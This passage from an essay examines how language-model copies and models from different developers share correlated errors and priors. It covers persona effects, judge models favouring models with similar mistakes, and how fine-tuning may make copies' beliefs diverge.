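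Irrelevant text in the prompt can matter more. Andrews and Sarkar added notes from the user, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a gut feeling from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting. Most of these notes made the forecasts less coherent, some by a factor of ten, so they must have changed some of the probabilities. Two copies could therefore disagree about a stock because of remarks that contain no information about it.

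Personas seem to affect forecasts less than one might expect. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) had a model forecast euro-area inflation, growth and unemployment under many personas, and the forecasts varied far less than those of human professionals. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, personas also produced less variation than there is among people.

Personas have a much larger effect on how models describe themselves. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The persona explained 92 percent of the variance in the models' self-reports, while the choice of model explained 0.3 percent. The studies measure different things, but they suggest that personas change a copy's apparent character more than its beliefs about the world. Copies with different personas might therefore resemble people with a common prior and different tastes.

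### Different models, similar mistakes

Models from different developers might be expected to disagree more than copies do, but they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
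|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised this rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

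In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are using their probabilities as well as their top answers. For each question, they multiplied two models' probabilities for each option and added up the products. They then averaged these sums across questions and adjusted the average for the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones were more similar to each other, even when they compared only models from different developers.

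This matters when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama answered 51 percent of the multiple-choice versions correctly, compared with 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

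Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But two forecasters who answered 0.5 to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors, so some of this correlation isn't due to shared misconceptions.

### Why similar answers don't show a common prior

Suppose Ann starts out as if she had seen 3 rainy days out of 10, and Bob as if he had seen 9 out of 10. Both then read the same record of 1,000 days, of which 400 were rainy. Ann's probability of rain becomes 403/1,010 and Bob's 409/1,010, both about 0.40. For a town without records, they would still say 0.3 and 0.9. Similarly, models with very different priors could give similar answers to exam questions if they trained on much of the same text. To find out whether their priors differ, researchers would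 have to test the models on topics that the shared text barely covers and see how they respond to new evidence.

Shared mistakes also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly:

| When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong | Both right | Both wrong | Odds that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
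| 10% of the time (independent mistakes) | 81% | 1% | 81 to 1 |
| 50% of the time | 85% | 5% | 17 to 1 |
| always | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |

In the last row, the second model adds nothing, like the second climate expert who studied the same data as the first. Real models can come close to this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, the best single model on 90.5 percent, and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

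### How copies drift apart

Copies that work for different users may build up different memories. If those memories are stored as text, the copies can exchange them, so this is mostly a difference in information. But a summary omits details, and a long history can make a model worse at using evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates moved further from Bayes' rule as an interaction went on. The companies that deploy the copies may also give them opposed goals or forbid them to share confidential records.

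Fine-tuning is harder to undo, because it changes the weights. Aumann was willing to count upbringing as information, and one could count training the same way. If fine-tuning worked exactly like conditioning on new documents, two fine-tuned versions would still share the base model's prior. But developers also reward models for things like tone and obedience. A reward for sounding confident could raise a model's stated probabilities without giving it any evidence. A fine-tuned copy also can't share what it has learned as easily as it could share a file of notes.

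There is little evidence on how far fine-tuning separates copies. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model with vision and a related text-only model gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong, so a good deal of extra training can leave most mistakes in place. But Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on some of their coin tests. Fine-tuning might therefore change how a model learns from evidence as well as its prior.

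How much disagreement a group of copies has to aggregate thus depends on what sets them apart:

| Copies | What differs | What remains after they share all their text |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights and same prompt | random choice of words | almost nothing |
| Same weights, different evidence | information | effects of order and wording |
| Same weights, different goals | tastes | tastes, and any effect of the instructions on beliefs |
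| Same base model, separate fine-tuning | weights | possibly both priors and tastes |

Copies in the first two rows have no real conflict of priors. They can put their evidence into one prompt and, if the order matters, average the answers over several orders. Copies with different goals still need weights for their utilities, but Harsanyi's theorem applies to them as long as their instructions don't change their beliefs. Only separately fine-tuned copies are likely to face Dick and Jane's problem, and their similar answers to exam questions could hide it.
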